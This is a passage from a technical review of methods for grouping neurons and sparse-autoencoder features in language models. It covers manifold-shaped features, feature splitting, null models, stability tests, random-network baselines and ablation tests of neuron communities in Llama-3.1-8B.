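Factorisation gives the most informative answer here, but not always a unique one. Suppose two neurons have strengths (2, 1) and (1, 2), so each belongs to both groups. Strengths of (2.24, 0) and (1.79, 1.34) produce the same similarities, apart from rounding, but the first neuron now belongs to only one group. This problem does not arise in the five-neuron example because each mechanism has neurons of its own, which determine the groups. The researcher must also choose the number of groups.

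### Features spread along a curve

Some concepts have no natural boundaries. Suppose 12 features cover a circle and each is similar only to its two neighbours. There are four ways to divide the circle into three runs of four features, and all have an n-cut of 0.75. A clustering algorithm will return one of them, even though its boundaries fit the features no better than those of the other three.

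In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) studied how sparse autoencoders represent such concepts. They ran Llama-3.1-8B on prompts that varied one quantity, such as the temperature in "Today it's {f} degrees Fahrenheit outside", and recorded the layer 19 activations at the last token. Temperatures and ages lay along lines, years along a helix, and days of the week around a circle, like the weekday circles in GPT-2 and Mistral. The paper calls these shapes *manifolds*. Moving the activations along a manifold changed the model's predictions smoothly, which suggests that the model uses their position on it.

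They trained autoencoders of five types, with 32,768 or 65,536 features, and considered three ways in which the features could represent a manifold:

- **Capture:** a small, fixed set of features describes the whole manifold, for example two features for a circle. All of them are active at every point.
- **Shattering:** each feature covers its own patch, and few are active at once.
- **Dilution:** several redundant features cover each patch, and their patches overlap.

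The autoencoders mostly showed dilution. When Bhalla and colleagues rebuilt a manifold from more and more features, the reconstruction kept improving well after the features outnumbered the dimensions. For the manifold of calendar years, most autoencoders had some features that fired on years with the same last digit and others that carried information about the decade. A clustering algorithm could put these two kinds in separate groups, even though locating a year on the helix requires both.

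To group the features, Bhalla and colleagues recorded each one as on (s_i = 1) or off (s_i = −1) and fitted an *Ising model*, which physicists developed to study magnets:

p(s) ∝ exp(Σ_i h_i s_i + Σ_(i<j) J_ij s_i s_j)

The number h_i accounts for how often feature i fires. The *coupling* J_ij measures how strongly features i and j fire together or avoid each other, given the state of all the other features. They then grouped the features by applying the Louvain algorithm to the absolute values of the couplings, and checked whether a few dimensions accounted for most of the variation in each group.

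Absolute values are useful here because features for different patches of a manifold tend to exclude each other. Suppose two features each fire on 10,000 of a million tokens. In a model with only these two features, the results would be:

| Tokens on which both fire | Phi | Coupling J |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0.49 | 1.32 |
| 100 (expected by chance) | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | −0.01 | −1.16 |

Unlike phi, the coupling clearly shows that the last pair occur together less often than expected by chance, and it is almost as strong as the first pair's coupling.

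Bhalla and colleagues first tested the method on artificial data made from 48 known manifolds, with four present in each sample. The couplings formed clear blocks when the autoencoder used about 8 to 16 features per sample. When it used fewer features, manifolds shared them and the blocks were weak, while using more broke single manifolds into several blocks.

For Llama, they compared five similarity measures on nine features, three each for colours, days and temperature. The couplings and the conditional probability of co-activation gave the clearest blocks, while decoder cosine and Pearson correlation failed to recover them. This is a small test, on features they had already selected using labelled data. But decoder cosine's failure is plausible, because the features that span a manifold can be almost at right angles.

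They then applied the method to an entire autoencoder without using labels. It found groups for temperature, colours and political bias, and one they had not been looking for, related to uncertainty in scientific measurements. But they call this kind of recovery "possible but unreliable", because many features respond to a mixture of things, which makes the couplings less clear. The couplings also correct only for other features in the dictionary, so two features that fire in texts on the same topic can still have a strong coupling if no other feature tracks that topic.

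The manifolds were more stable across autoencoders than the features were. Features from different autoencoders matched poorly by direction, but their activity on points from the same manifold matched well. This is a reason to study the space spanned by a group of features rather than the individual features, and to describe an input by its position in that space. Bhalla and colleagues recovered the manifold's shape more faithfully by projecting the model's activations onto that space than by plotting the features' strengths.

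### Groups created by the size of the dictionary

A larger feature dictionary often splits one broad feature into several narrower ones, which is called *feature splitting*. A related problem is *absorption*, where a broad feature stops firing on cases that a narrower feature covers. For example, a pet feature might fire on rabbits and hamsters but not on cats, because the cat feature already includes the pet direction.

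*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) gives a small example in which a network represents a cat as the sum of a *pet* direction and a *cat* direction, and a dog as the sum of *pet* and *dog*. A dictionary with one feature learns a blend of all three directions, which is active on both animals. With two features, it learns *pet + cat* and *pet + dog*, so no feature is active on both. With three, it learns each direction separately, including the general *pet* direction.

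The similarities change with the dictionary even though the network does not. If the three underlying directions are at right angles and cats and dogs are equally common but never appear together, the similarities are:

| Dictionary | Pair of features | Decoder cosine | Jaccard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two features | *pet + cat* and *pet + dog* | 0.5 | 0 |
| Three features | *pet* and *cat* | 0 | 0.5 |
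| Three features | *cat* and *dog* | 0 | 0 |

Clustering by direction would find a relationship only in the smaller dictionary, and clustering by co-activation would find one only in the larger dictionary.

According to *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026), even an optimal dictionary can split features, so splitting is not just a failure of training. In its analysis, dictionary learning favours features that can switch off without changing the range of values the others can take. *Pet* and *cat* violate this condition, because when *pet* is off, *cat* must be off too.

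Bushnaq and colleagues measured how often splitting happens. They trained transcoders with about 4,000 and 32,000 features for each layer of their model, and counted two features as a match if the cosine similarity of their output directions exceeded 0.5. On average across layers, 57.0% of the features in use in the smaller transcoders had more than one match in the larger ones. For their parameter decomposition, the figure was only 2.7% when they made a similar eightfold increase, from half to four times the usual number of subcomponents. Cut-offs between 0.3 and 0.7 gave qualitatively similar results.

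The gap may exaggerate the advantage of parameter decomposition, because its subcomponents match poorly between training runs even of the same size. When Bushnaq and colleagues changed only the random seed, the average cosine similarity between a subcomponent's output direction and its best match was 0.48, compared with 0.81 for transcoder features. Many subcomponents may therefore have had no match above 0.5, let alone two.

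The number of units in use is better evidence. It grew almost in proportion to the size of the transcoders, but stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 for the parameter decomposition at all four sizes tested. The training method helps explain why the decomposition's count stayed so steady. Subcomponents that an input does not need must be removable in any combination, so training switches various subsets of them back on and requires the output to stay the same. If the decomposition replaced one mechanism with ten narrow copies, switching on the nine unneeded copies would make the output much too large.

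Transcoders and autoencoders split features more in some layers than in others. *Circuits, Features, and Heuristics in Molecular Transformers* (2025) studied models of chemical structures. In early layers, more than 80% of the features in a small dictionary had a match in a larger one with a cosine similarity above 0.9. The share was lower in deeper layers. A close match does not rule out splitting, since the larger dictionary can keep a feature and also add narrower versions of it.

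The simplest safeguard is to repeat the clustering with dictionaries of several sizes and see which groups persist. This requires matching features between dictionaries, and one-to-one matching fails if one feature has split into three. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (2026) instead divides each feature's weight among its counterparts in the other dictionary, much as soft assignment divides a unit among groups. For example, a broad pet feature could match a cat feature and a dog feature in equal parts. The researcher still has to choose whether to compare directions, activations, effects or written descriptions, because each can give different matches.

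### Units that belong to no group

K-means and standard spectral clustering assign every unit to a group, even units that are unrelated to all of the groups. Suppose ten neurons share a function and have a similarity of 0.8 to each other. If the algorithm adds ten unrelated neurons, each with a similarity of 0.05 to every other neuron, the average similarity within the group falls from 0.8 to 0.23. Ablating the group then also removes ten neurons with other functions, so the result is harder to interpret.

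Some methods can leave units ungrouped. DBSCAN labels units outside dense regions as noise. An agglomerative tree cut at a suitable height leaves unrelated units in groups of one, and so does the Constant Potts Model with a suitable γ.

The language-model method that Patel and colleagues developed can also leave features ungrouped. GPT-5 mini first writes a description of each feature from five texts that activate it and the tokens it promotes or suppresses. It then groups the features by the meaning of these descriptions:

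1. It reads the descriptions of the 50 most influential features, along with the prompt and the model's top three predictions. It names a set of supernodes and assigns features to them, leaving out any that seem irrelevant.
2. It reads the remaining descriptions 50 at a time. Each feature joins an existing supernode, stays ungrouped or, rarely, starts a new supernode.
3. It reviews the result, drops irrelevant supernodes, merges equivalent ones and moves misplaced features.

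Under the instructions, the grouping depends on the prompt. For the question about Dallas, the features for neighbouring states might form one supernode and those for Texas another.

Patel and colleagues applied the method to transcoder features and MLP neurons from Gemma 2 2B, using the same 100 questions about capitals:

| Units | Average number per question | Grouped | Share grouped |
|---|---|---|---|
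| Transcoder features | 44.6 | 26.8 | 60.2% |
| MLP neurons | 148.1 | 32.1 | 21.6% |

They suggest that many neurons do not represent a clear concept. However, they kept more neurons than features per question so that similar numbers of each would be grouped. The additional neurons had less influence on the answer, so some may have been left out of the groups because they were less relevant. The instructions also discouraged groups for punctuation and common function words, so a neuron with a clear but uninformative role could be left out too. A fairer comparison would use the same number of neurons and features, or sets that account for the same share of the influence on the answer.

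Leaving units out can also lose useful ones. For three questions, the method found no transcoder group for the intermediate state or country. Patel and colleagues checked these questions and found relevant features in two of them. With neurons, the method missed *Vermont* as the link between Burlington and Montpelier, although it found a Vermont group among the transcoder features.

Grouping by meaning is also limited because features with related descriptions may not form a mechanism. Earlier research found that language models can add numbers through two parallel pathways, one for the exact digits and one for the approximate size of the answer. When Patel and colleagues tried their method on about 200 addition problems, only 12 of the 1,885 resulting supernodes had names that referred to an arithmetic mechanism. About 65% were named for symbols in the problem, such as particular digits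 or the plus sign. The groups therefore revealed little about how the model adds, even though they were coherent. On a sample of 20 problems, they scored 87% on the test of picking out a group's member from ten features.

### Parts that work together without being alike

Successive steps in a computation can have very different activations and effects. Bushnaq and colleagues traced how their model predicts *her* after "The princess lost". At the word *princess*, subcomponents in the first MLP layer pass a signal to a value subcomponent in the last attention layer. That layer carries the signal to the word *lost*, where an output subcomponent promotes *her*. Ablating the output subcomponent changes the top prediction to *his*.

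The subcomponents at the beginning and end of this pathway act at different tokens. One of the early ones responds to both female names and scientific text, so it would not closely resemble the later ones even if they were compared over a longer window. The same problem affects query 308 and key 218, which together detect *it is* but are important at different words, one at *is* and the other at *it*. Bushnaq and colleagues' own clustering method counts how often subcomponents are important at the same token, so it would be unlikely to merge these two.

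A better way to find such parts is to measure how they influence each other instead of how similar they are. For a query and a key, Bushnaq and colleagues calculate the dot product of their output directions, adjusted for the distance between the two tokens. By this measure, query 308 interacted most strongly with keys 218 and 485. For other pairs, the researchers multiply the gradient of the later subcomponent's activation by the activation and causal importance of the earlier one. They block gradients through all other subcomponents to measure only direct influence. A researcher can then cluster the graph of influences, although gradient-based estimates can be misleading for large changes.

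Even units with a perfect relationship can have no pairwise similarity. Suppose features A and B are each active half the time, independently of each other, and feature C computes their *exclusive-or*, which is active when exactly one of them is:

| A | B | C | Share of inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 25% |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 25% |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 25% |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 25% |

A and C are active together on 25% of inputs, exactly the rate expected by chance, so their correlation is zero. The same is true of the other two pairs. Nonlinear pairwise measures don't help either, because any two of the features are independent, even though together they determine the third.

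The Ising model that Bhalla and colleagues used would also miss this relationship, because it reproduces only how often each feature fires and how often each pair fires together. All three couplings would be zero, and the model would give each of the eight possible combinations a probability of 1/8, even though four of them never occur.

Exclusive-or is this well hidden only if the inputs are active half the time. In general, if B is active on a share p of inputs,

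cov(A, C) = var(A) × (1 − 2p)

If A and B are each active on 10% of inputs, A and C have a correlation of 0.62. The complete failure is therefore less likely for sparse features than for neurons active about half the time.

One remedy is to test three units at once. If we code active as 1 and inactive as −1, the average product of A, B and C is −1, compared with 0 for three independent features that are each active half the time. But the 9,972 subcomponents in use in Bushnaq and colleagues' model form about 165 billion triples, and many would look unusual by chance.

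If the network computes C from A and B, intervening on A and B is more practical than searching through triples. Switching A on raises C by 1 when B is off and lowers it by 1 when B is on. These effects average to zero, but their absolute values average to 1, so a researcher who takes absolute values before averaging will find the link from A to C. Intervening on B reveals the link from B to C in the same way.

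## Testing whether a cluster is real

A clustering algorithm returns groups whether its input reflects the structure of a network, the topics of a corpus or random noise. Researchers can check the groups in four ways:

- **Comparison with a null model:** run the same procedure on data that lack the structure in question, and see whether the real groups score higher.
- **Stability:** change something that should not matter, such as the random seed, and see whether the same groups return.
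- **Prediction on held-out data:** see whether the groups also fit inputs that played no part in forming them.
- **Intervention:** ablate or amplify a group and see whether the output changes as expected.

These tests catch different errors. A group of features that share a topic can beat a null model, reappear with every seed and fit new text, but ablating it may have no effect. And ablating a random group of neurons can have a large effect because the group happens to include one important neuron.

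### High modularity by chance

*Modularity from Fluctuations in Random Graphs and Complex Networks* (Guimerà, Sales-Pardo and Amaral, 2004) showed that graphs with no built-in groups can still have high modularity scores. In one example, every pair of 200 nodes has a 2% chance of a link, which gives about 400 links. If we divide the nodes into seven groups at random, each group contains about 8 links. But there are so many possible divisions that one of them typically has about 36 links in every group. Those groups contain 63% of all links, which gives a modularity score of about 0.49.

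For a random graph with S nodes and an average of k links per node, they give this approximation for the highest score:

Q ≈ (1 − 2/√S) × (2/k)^(2/3)

In a random graph with 1,000 nodes, the best partition has an estimated modularity of 0.59 with 4 links per node and 0.32 with 10. A researcher who keeps only each neuron's few strongest links can therefore get high modularity from noise.

The null model should also match how the links are distributed across nodes. In simulations, *Partitioning and modularity of graphs with arbitrary degree distribution* found that the highest modularity score for a random graph is proportional to the average of √k divided by the average of k, where k is a node's number of links. This ratio is 0.32 if every node has 10 links, but 0.27 if half the nodes have 1 link and half have 19.

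A graph can score higher than this null model without having separate groups. Suppose 1,000 features lie around a circle, each linked to its five nearest neighbours on either side. According to another formula from Guimerà and colleagues, the best division scores about 0.89, compared with 0.32 for a random graph with the same number of links. Yet the boundaries between its groups are as arbitrary as those on the smaller circle in the previous section.

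### A null model for correlations

The usual modularity score expects a similarity of d_i d_j / 2m between units i and j. MacMahon and Garlaschelli (2013), in *Community detection for correlation matrices*, worked out what this means when the similarities are correlations. Scale each unit's activations to a mean of zero and a variance of one, and let X be the sum of all the units' activations at each token. If we include each unit's correlation of 1 with itself, its degree is its covariance with X, and 2m is the variance of X. The expected value is therefore

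d_i d_j / 2m = r(i, X) × r(j, X)

If the units were independent, the expected correlation between any two of them would be zero. The usual score instead compares their correlation with a baseline that depends on how closely each of the two follows the summed activity of all units.

This creates a bias when groups differ in size. Suppose 100 neurons form groups of 80, 10 and 10, with correlations of 1 within groups and 0 between them. Under the usual null model, the expected correlation is 80 × 80 / 6,600 = 0.97 within the large group, but only 10 × 10 / 6,600 = 0.015 within a small one. A pair in the large group with a correlation of 0.9 would fall below the expected value, so it would lower the score of any grouping that kept the two neurons together. If all the groups were the same size, the expected value would be the same for every pair and would not affect the choice of groups. MacMahon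 and Garlaschelli also show that adding a resolution parameter does not remove the bias.

Correlations constrain one another, so randomly rewiring the correlation matrix is not a suitable null model. If neuron A has a correlation of 0.9 with both B and C, then B and C must have a correlation of at least 0.62. *Introduction to correlation networks* (2023) therefore recommends comparing the data with random correlation matrices, not random graphs. The simplest way to produce one is to shuffle the activations and recalculate every correlation.

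The choice of null model also affects whether a correlation matrix appears to have significant communities. *Configuration model for correlation matrices preserving the node strength* (2018) generated matrices that keep each unit's total correlation but are otherwise random. Under one existing null model, these randomized matrices had significant communities for every dataset. Under a different null model, none of five real correlation matrices did.

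### Noise from a limited sample

Even independent units have small nonzero correlations in a finite sample. The effect is easiest to see in the eigenvalues, which spectral methods use to find groups. For n independent units, every eigenvalue of the true correlation matrix is 1. With T independent samples, the measured eigenvalues follow the *Marchenko–Pastur distribution*, which spreads them between

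(1 − √(n/T))² and (1 + √(n/T))²

For 10,000 units and 100,000 samples, these limits are 0.47 and 1.73. The error in each correlation is tiny, and with bell-shaped activations, almost certainly no correlation would exceed 0.02. But an eigenvector combines thousands of units, so the errors can add up.

Eigenvalues above the upper limit predicted for uncorrelated data suggest real structure. MacMahon and Garlaschelli studied 445 stocks over 2,500 trading days, for which the upper limit is about 2. The largest eigenvalue was about 175, and a few others also exceeded the limit. When they shuffled each stock's daily returns, the eigenvalues matched the predicted distribution.

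The largest eigenvalue reflected the whole market rising and falling together, so the paper removed this common movement as well as the noise before looking for groups. A network may need a similar correction if many units become more active on the same tokens, although the paper warns that neither the common movement nor the noise can always be removed cleanly.

Comparing eigenvalues with the upper limit can miss small groups. Six neurons with pairwise correlations of 0.05 have a true eigenvalue of 1 + 5 × 0.05 = 1.25, well below the limit of 1.73. Yet each of those correlations is about 16 times its standard error, so a test of individual pairs would easily detect them.

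The formula also assumes independent samples, but neighbouring tokens are not independent. If every run of ten tokens produced identical activations, the 100,000 tokens would count as only 10,000 samples, and the upper limit would rise from 1.73 to 4. An eigenvalue of 3, which looks like structure under the original limit, could then be noise. The dependence in real text is more complicated, so it is safer to estimate the limit by shuffling the data while keeping neighbouring tokens together.

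### What each shuffle tests

A shuffle tests only for the structure it destroys. Any structure the shuffle keeps is present in both the real and shuffled data, so it cannot explain a difference between them.

| Shuffle | What it keeps | What a higher real score suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Put each unit's activations in a separate random order | How often and how strongly each unit is active | The units are related in some way, perhaps only by topic |
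| Shift each unit's whole record by a different random distance | Also the unit's bursts of activity | The relationship is not due to bursts alone |
| Shuffle each unit's activations only within each document | How active each unit is in each document | The units are related beyond sharing documents |
| Rewire a graph while keeping each node's number of links | How well connected each unit is | Particular units have links to each other, not just many links |
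| Shuffle the weights within each layer, as Filan and colleagues did | The values of the weights | The arrangement of the weights matters |
| Replace the weights with random ones | The architecture and the text | The structure depends on training |
| Exchange units between groups in the same layer | The size and layers of each group | It matters which units are grouped together |

The two code features from the earlier example fire independently of each other within code and never fire in prose. Their similarity would be higher than under the first shuffle, because that shuffle spreads their activity over both code and prose, but not higher than under the third, which keeps their activity in code.

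### Features of untrained networks

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested whether features look interpretable only because a network has learned something. They trained sparse autoencoders on the residual stream of Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on four altered versions of the models:

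| Version | What it keeps |
|---|---|
| Random weights and random token embeddings | The mean and variance of each trained weight matrix |
| Random weights with the trained embeddings | Also the learned vector for each token |
| The model before training | The architecture and the original starting weights |
| The trained model with a new random vector for every token | The trained weights, but no information about which word is present |

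For each of 100 features sampled from each autoencoder, a language model read examples of text that activated the feature and wrote an explanation of it. The model then used the explanation to judge whether marked tokens in other examples activated the feature.

In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped. Only the version with a new vector for every token scored near chance. In the smallest models, features from random networks scored noticeably lower than features from trained ones.

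A likely reason is that text has structure before the network processes it. A word enters the network as the same vector each time, and random layers can preserve enough of this pattern for an autoencoder to learn a feature for the word. Heap and colleagues also found signs in small artificial networks that random layers can make such patterns clearer, but did not establish which effect matters more in transformers.

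A different measure did separate trained models from random ones. This was the entropy of each feature's activation over tokens, which measures how widely the activation is spread. A feature that fires on a single token has an entropy of 0 bits, while one that fires equally on eight tokens has an entropy of 3 bits. In trained models the entropy rose in later layers, which suggests that the features there are more abstract. In random models it was generally lower and did not rise in the same way.

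Heap and colleagues' result matters for clustering, although they did not cluster the features. Features for *flour*, *oven* and *butter* will be active in the same recipes even if the network is random, so they could form a group with a convincing label. To check for this, a researcher should repeat the whole procedure, including training the autoencoder, on a random network and compare the resulting groups with the original ones.

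### Stability

Repeating the procedure is most informative if the researcher changes one thing at a time:

- **The seed of the clustering algorithm.** If the groups change, several divisions probably score almost equally well.
- **The text.** New samples should consist of whole documents, because tokens from the same document are not independent. A different kind of corpus is a harder test, since it can separate features that merely share a topic.
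- **The number of groups or the resolution.** A group that appears at only one setting may depend on that choice.
- **The feature dictionary.** A group may depend on which features one training run happened to learn.

A single agreement score can hide that small groups are unstable. A group of 900 neurons contains 404,550 pairs, while a group of six contains 15. The adjusted Rand index counts pairs, so it can stay close to 1 even if the smaller group disappears.

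It is more useful to record how often each pair of neurons shares a group across runs. If four neurons stay together in 95 of 100 runs and a fifth joins them in only 40, the first four form a stable core and the fifth's membership is doubtful. But an algorithm can repeat the same mistake on every run. Minimising the normalised cut divided the long path of neurons near its middle, and would do so each time.

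For learned features, the dictionary is a major source of instability. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two sparse autoencoders on the same layer of Pythia 160M, changing only the random starting weights. Both had 32,768 features and saw the same 8 billion tokens in the same order.

"Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features" paired the features of two autoencoders one to one to maximise the average cosine similarity, once using the encoder directions and once using the decoder directions. A feature counted as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Only 42% of the features were shared. With nine autoencoders, about 35% of each one's features were absent from all the others. Two runs of a larger autoencoder, with 131,000 features and trained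 on Llama 3 8B, shared only 30%.

Longer training increased the overlap, while more features, or more active features per token, reduced it. These autoencoders kept a fixed number of features active at each token. An older design, which penalises activity instead, gave more consistent features. Earlier studies that used it with smaller dictionaries found that more than 90% of features were shared in GPT-2.

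Each of these comparisons used the same fixed network for both dictionaries, so the network cannot have caused the differences between them. These differences make it hard to find the same *group* of features in a second dictionary. If each feature had an independent 42% chance of a match, all the features in a group of five would have matches only about 1% of the time. Even without close matches, the second dictionary may represent the same information in other directions, so a researcher can compare the spaces the two groups span, the text that activates them, or the effects of ablating them. Groups of neurons avoid this particular problem because the neurons of a trained network are fixed.

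### Held-out data and circular evidence

An algorithm that searches for high similarities will partly select pairs whose measured similarity is high by chance. Suppose 10,000 unrelated neurons have normally distributed activations on 1,000 independent tokens. The 1,000 most similar of their 50 million pairs would all have correlations above about 0.13. On 1,000 new tokens, the average correlation of the same pairs would be close to zero. The new tokens should come from different documents, because tokens from the same documents may reproduce some of the chance similarities.

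Held-out data cannot correct a misleading measure of similarity. If two features fire together only because both respond to recipes, they will also fire together on new recipes. A different kind of measurement provides more independent evidence, such as forming groups from activations and then testing the groups' effects.

The silhouette score can be circular for this reason, because it often uses the same distances that the algorithm used to form the groups. For example, many points spaced evenly along a line have no clusters, but splitting the line in the middle gives an average silhouette score of 0.63. Choosing the number of groups with the best silhouette score and then reporting that score as evidence of clusters makes the problem worse.

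A plausible label is also weak evidence. People and language models can find a theme in many collections of text, and Heap and colleagues showed that features of random networks can receive accurate explanations. Paulo and Belrose found that features that appeared in only one of two dictionaries can too. One such feature responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases. Its explanation scored 0.865 out of 1, but its nearest counterpart in the other dictionary had a similarity of only 0.10 and responded to fragments of words. Features that appeared in both dictionaries did score higher on average.

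A cluster's label is more useful when it gives predictions that could fail. A researcher can write the label from some examples, choose other inputs that fit it without looking at their activations, and then check whether those inputs activate the group. Labelling and scoring random groups in the same way shows how much of the score comes from the labeller's ability to find a theme in any group.

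### Early experiments on removing clusters

In *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021) made one of the first systematic attempts to test neuron clusters by intervention. They applied spectral clustering to image classifiers, using either connection weights or correlations between activations. They then divided each cluster by layer, switched off one piece at a time and measured the loss of accuracy. For comparison, they switched off 19 random groups of the same size in the same layer.

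Two statistics summarise the comparison between clusters and random groups. The *Fisher statistic* is the average of −log p, where p is a cluster's rank among the random groups, written as a fraction that is low for the most damaging clusters. It is about 0.98 if the clusters are no different from random groups. The *effect measure* is the average of 2x / (x + μ), where x is the damage from removing a cluster and μ is the average damage from removing a random group. It is 1 if x and μ are equal.

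These are the results for clusters based on the weights of the whole network:

| Network and images | Fisher statistic (chance: 0.98) | Effect measure (equal damage: 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, digits | 2.13 | 1.12 |
| Small convolutional, digits | 1.29 | 0.84 |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | 1.50 | 0.68 |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 2.54 | 1.21 |
| ResNet18, ImageNet | 1.42 | 0.93 |

The Fisher statistic is above chance in every network, but in three of them the average cluster did less damage than a random group. This can happen because the Fisher statistic gives extra weight to the most damaging clusters. Suppose three of ten clusters do more damage than all 19 random groups, while the other seven each do less than 15 of the 19. The Fisher statistic is about 1.28, still above chance. Clustering therefore found some important groups, but belonging to a cluster was not good evidence of importance.

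Hod and colleagues also tested whether clusters were specialised. Removing a cluster usually did not affect image classes much more unevenly than removing a random group of neurons did. However, a single artificial image could often activate a whole cluster unusually strongly. This second test is partly circular for clusters based on correlated activations, whose neurons already tend to be active together. It is more informative for clusters based on weights, which passed it in the ImageNet networks but not consistently in the smaller ones. Repeating some of the experiments with 8 or 12 clusters instead of 16 gave similar results.

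### Neuron communities in Llama-3.1-8B

The study of Llama-3.1-8B by Shilov and colleagues combines several of these tests on a much larger scale. They collected 10 million prompts from educational web pages, Wikipedia and mathematical text, plus about half a million chosen for particular skills. For each prompt, they scored every MLP neuron at the last token by

a = | h × ∂ log p / ∂h |

where h is the neuron's activation and p is the probability of the model's top prediction. The score estimates how much the neuron influences the prediction. As a check, they looked for neurons in layer 18 that earlier research had linked to arithmetic. The 40 highest-scoring neurons in that layer included 17 of the 28 known for addition and 14 of the 15 known for calculations with weekdays.

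Next, they built the graph described earlier, which links neurons that are often among the five most influential in their layers on the same prompts. Each link's weight is a *z-score*, the number of standard deviations by which the pair's count of shared prompts exceeds the count expected by chance. Suppose two neurons are each in the top five on 1% of 10 million prompts. By chance, they should appear together on about 1,000 prompts, with a standard deviation of about 32. If they appear together on 10,000, the z-score is about 285. The graph included only pairs from layers 0 to 29 with a z-score of at least 8.

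The researchers then divided the graph at six resolutions, from 32 to 1,024, using the Leiden algorithm with the Constant Potts Model. Under this model, each resolution acts as a threshold on the average z-score between groups. Finally, they removed 17 neurons that were influential on more than 20% of prompts, discarded groups with more than 128 neurons, and pooled the remaining groups as candidate *communities*.

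The z-scores also depend on corpus size. With 1 million prompts and the same frequencies, the pair above would have a z-score of only about 90. At a resolution of 128, the method would then favour separating the two neurons, whereas it favoured joining them in the larger corpus. Shilov and colleagues report that their communities are sensitive to both the data and the resolution, but not how often the same communities reappear with a new sample or seed.

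They tested the communities on another 10 million prompts. On each prompt, a community had to pass three tests within the same set of layers:

- **Necessity:** ablating the community's neurons changes the prediction, with a KL divergence of at least 0.7.
- **Sufficiency:** ablating all the other MLP neurons in those layers, except the few that are nearly always influential, leaves the prediction almost unchanged, with a KL divergence of at most 0.2.
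- **Layer necessity:** ablating the community as well as those other neurons changes the prediction, again by at least 0.7.

The third test is needed because some layers hardly matter for some prompts. If the model performs about as well without a layer, keeping any small group of its neurons will appear sufficient.

The 10.3% coverage reported earlier is the share of held-out prompts on which at least one community passed all three tests. It fell to 8.7% when the same community had to account for at least four layers, and to 3.3% for at least twelve. When communities were limited to 16 neurons, coverage was still about 6.7%. These figures cover only the MLP neurons in the tested layers at the last token, so they do not mean that a community explains the whole prediction.

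The communities fit new prompts about as well as the prompts used to find them. The same six resolutions covered 10.21% of the original prompts and 10.28% of the new ones. This rules out overfitting to particular prompts, but both sets came from the same mixture of sources, so it does not test the communities on unfamiliar kinds of text.

### The random baseline

The 3% random baseline is not directly comparable with the 10.3%, because Shilov and colleagues ran it in a smaller experiment that used 1 million prompts to find the communities. On the same 852,263 test prompts, the first 10,000 real communities covered 9.94% and the first 10,000 shuffled ones covered 2.91%, so the real communities covered about 3.4 times as many prompts.

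The baseline was built by exchanging neurons, within each layer, between communities that had passed on at least one prompt. Each shuffled community kept its size and its layers, and each neuron appeared as often as before. The comparison is demanding because every neuron in the shuffled communities comes from a successful one, so the difference in coverage must come from how the neurons are grouped.

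Much of the 2.91% may come from single neurons. A prompt counts even if a community accounts for only one layer, and some communities have only one neuron in a given layer. If that neuron passes the tests alone, it can also pass after the shuffle moves it to another community. A baseline for communities that account for at least four layers would better test whether the neurons work as a group.

The same experiment shows how much depends on the measure of influence:

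| Score used to choose neurons | Prompts covered |
|---|---|
| Activation × gradient | 9.94% |
| Gradient alone | 6.31% |
| Activation alone | 2.72% |
| Shuffled communities | 2.91% |

Communities of neurons chosen by activation alone did no better than the shuffled ones. This fits the earlier evidence that a unit's response to the input poorly predicts its effect on the output.

Most of the confirmed communities perform narrow tasks. The language model GPT-5.6 Terra classified a sample of them by task, with 42.3% completing common phrases and 19.5% suppressing particular words. Only 2.9% dealt with grammar, but they accounted for 15.3% of the prompts that the sample explained. Shilov and colleagues treat these categories as illustrations because the labels may be inaccurate or too broad.

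### Why single ablations miss a group

The community for words after *an* has been tested most thoroughly. It passed the three tests on 20,339 held-out prompts, 99.7% of which ended in *an*. This shows that the community is specific to *an*, but not that it matters for most uses of the word. The earlier test on 8,000 prompts ending in *an* does show that, because Shilov and colleagues chose those prompts regardless of whether the community had passed the three tests on them.

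The median KL divergence there was 4.99 when the six neurons were removed, and 0.053 when their layers kept only those six and four nearly always influential neurons. When the layers kept only the four, it was 3.15, which is lower than when only the six were removed. Other neurons in those layers may therefore push the prediction the wrong way when the six are missing.

Removing six random neurons had almost no effect. That alone would be weak evidence, because most neurons matter little on any given prompt. The results for smaller sets of the six are more informative. In the further test on 100 prompts, all ones on which the community had passed, the researchers tried all 64 subsets, keeping only the same four other neurons in those layers. There is one neuron in each layer, so the layer number identifies it:

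| Neurons kept | Mean KL divergence |
|---|---|
| All six | 0.06 |
| Any five | 0.06 to 0.07 |
| Layers 5 and 14 | 0.07 |
| Layers 5 and 12 | about 0.2 |
| Layer 14 only | 0.68 |
| Layers 2, 8, 12 and 13 | 0.65 |
| Layers 2, 8 and 13 | 2.20 |
| None | 4.56 |

Single ablations don't detect this group because the six separate effects add up to at most 0.06, while removing all six members together raises the divergence by 4.5.

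Keeping one neuron at a time gives a different but also incomplete picture. The layer 14 neuron produces most of the group's effect by itself, but the other five can replace it almost perfectly, and the neurons in layers 5 and 12 can largely replace it on their own. To find such substitutes, researchers have to remove and keep several neurons at once. The number of combinations doubles with each added neuron, so a complete test is easy for six neurons but would need more than a million combinations for 20. For larger groups, researchers can test the whole group first and then a sample of its subsets.
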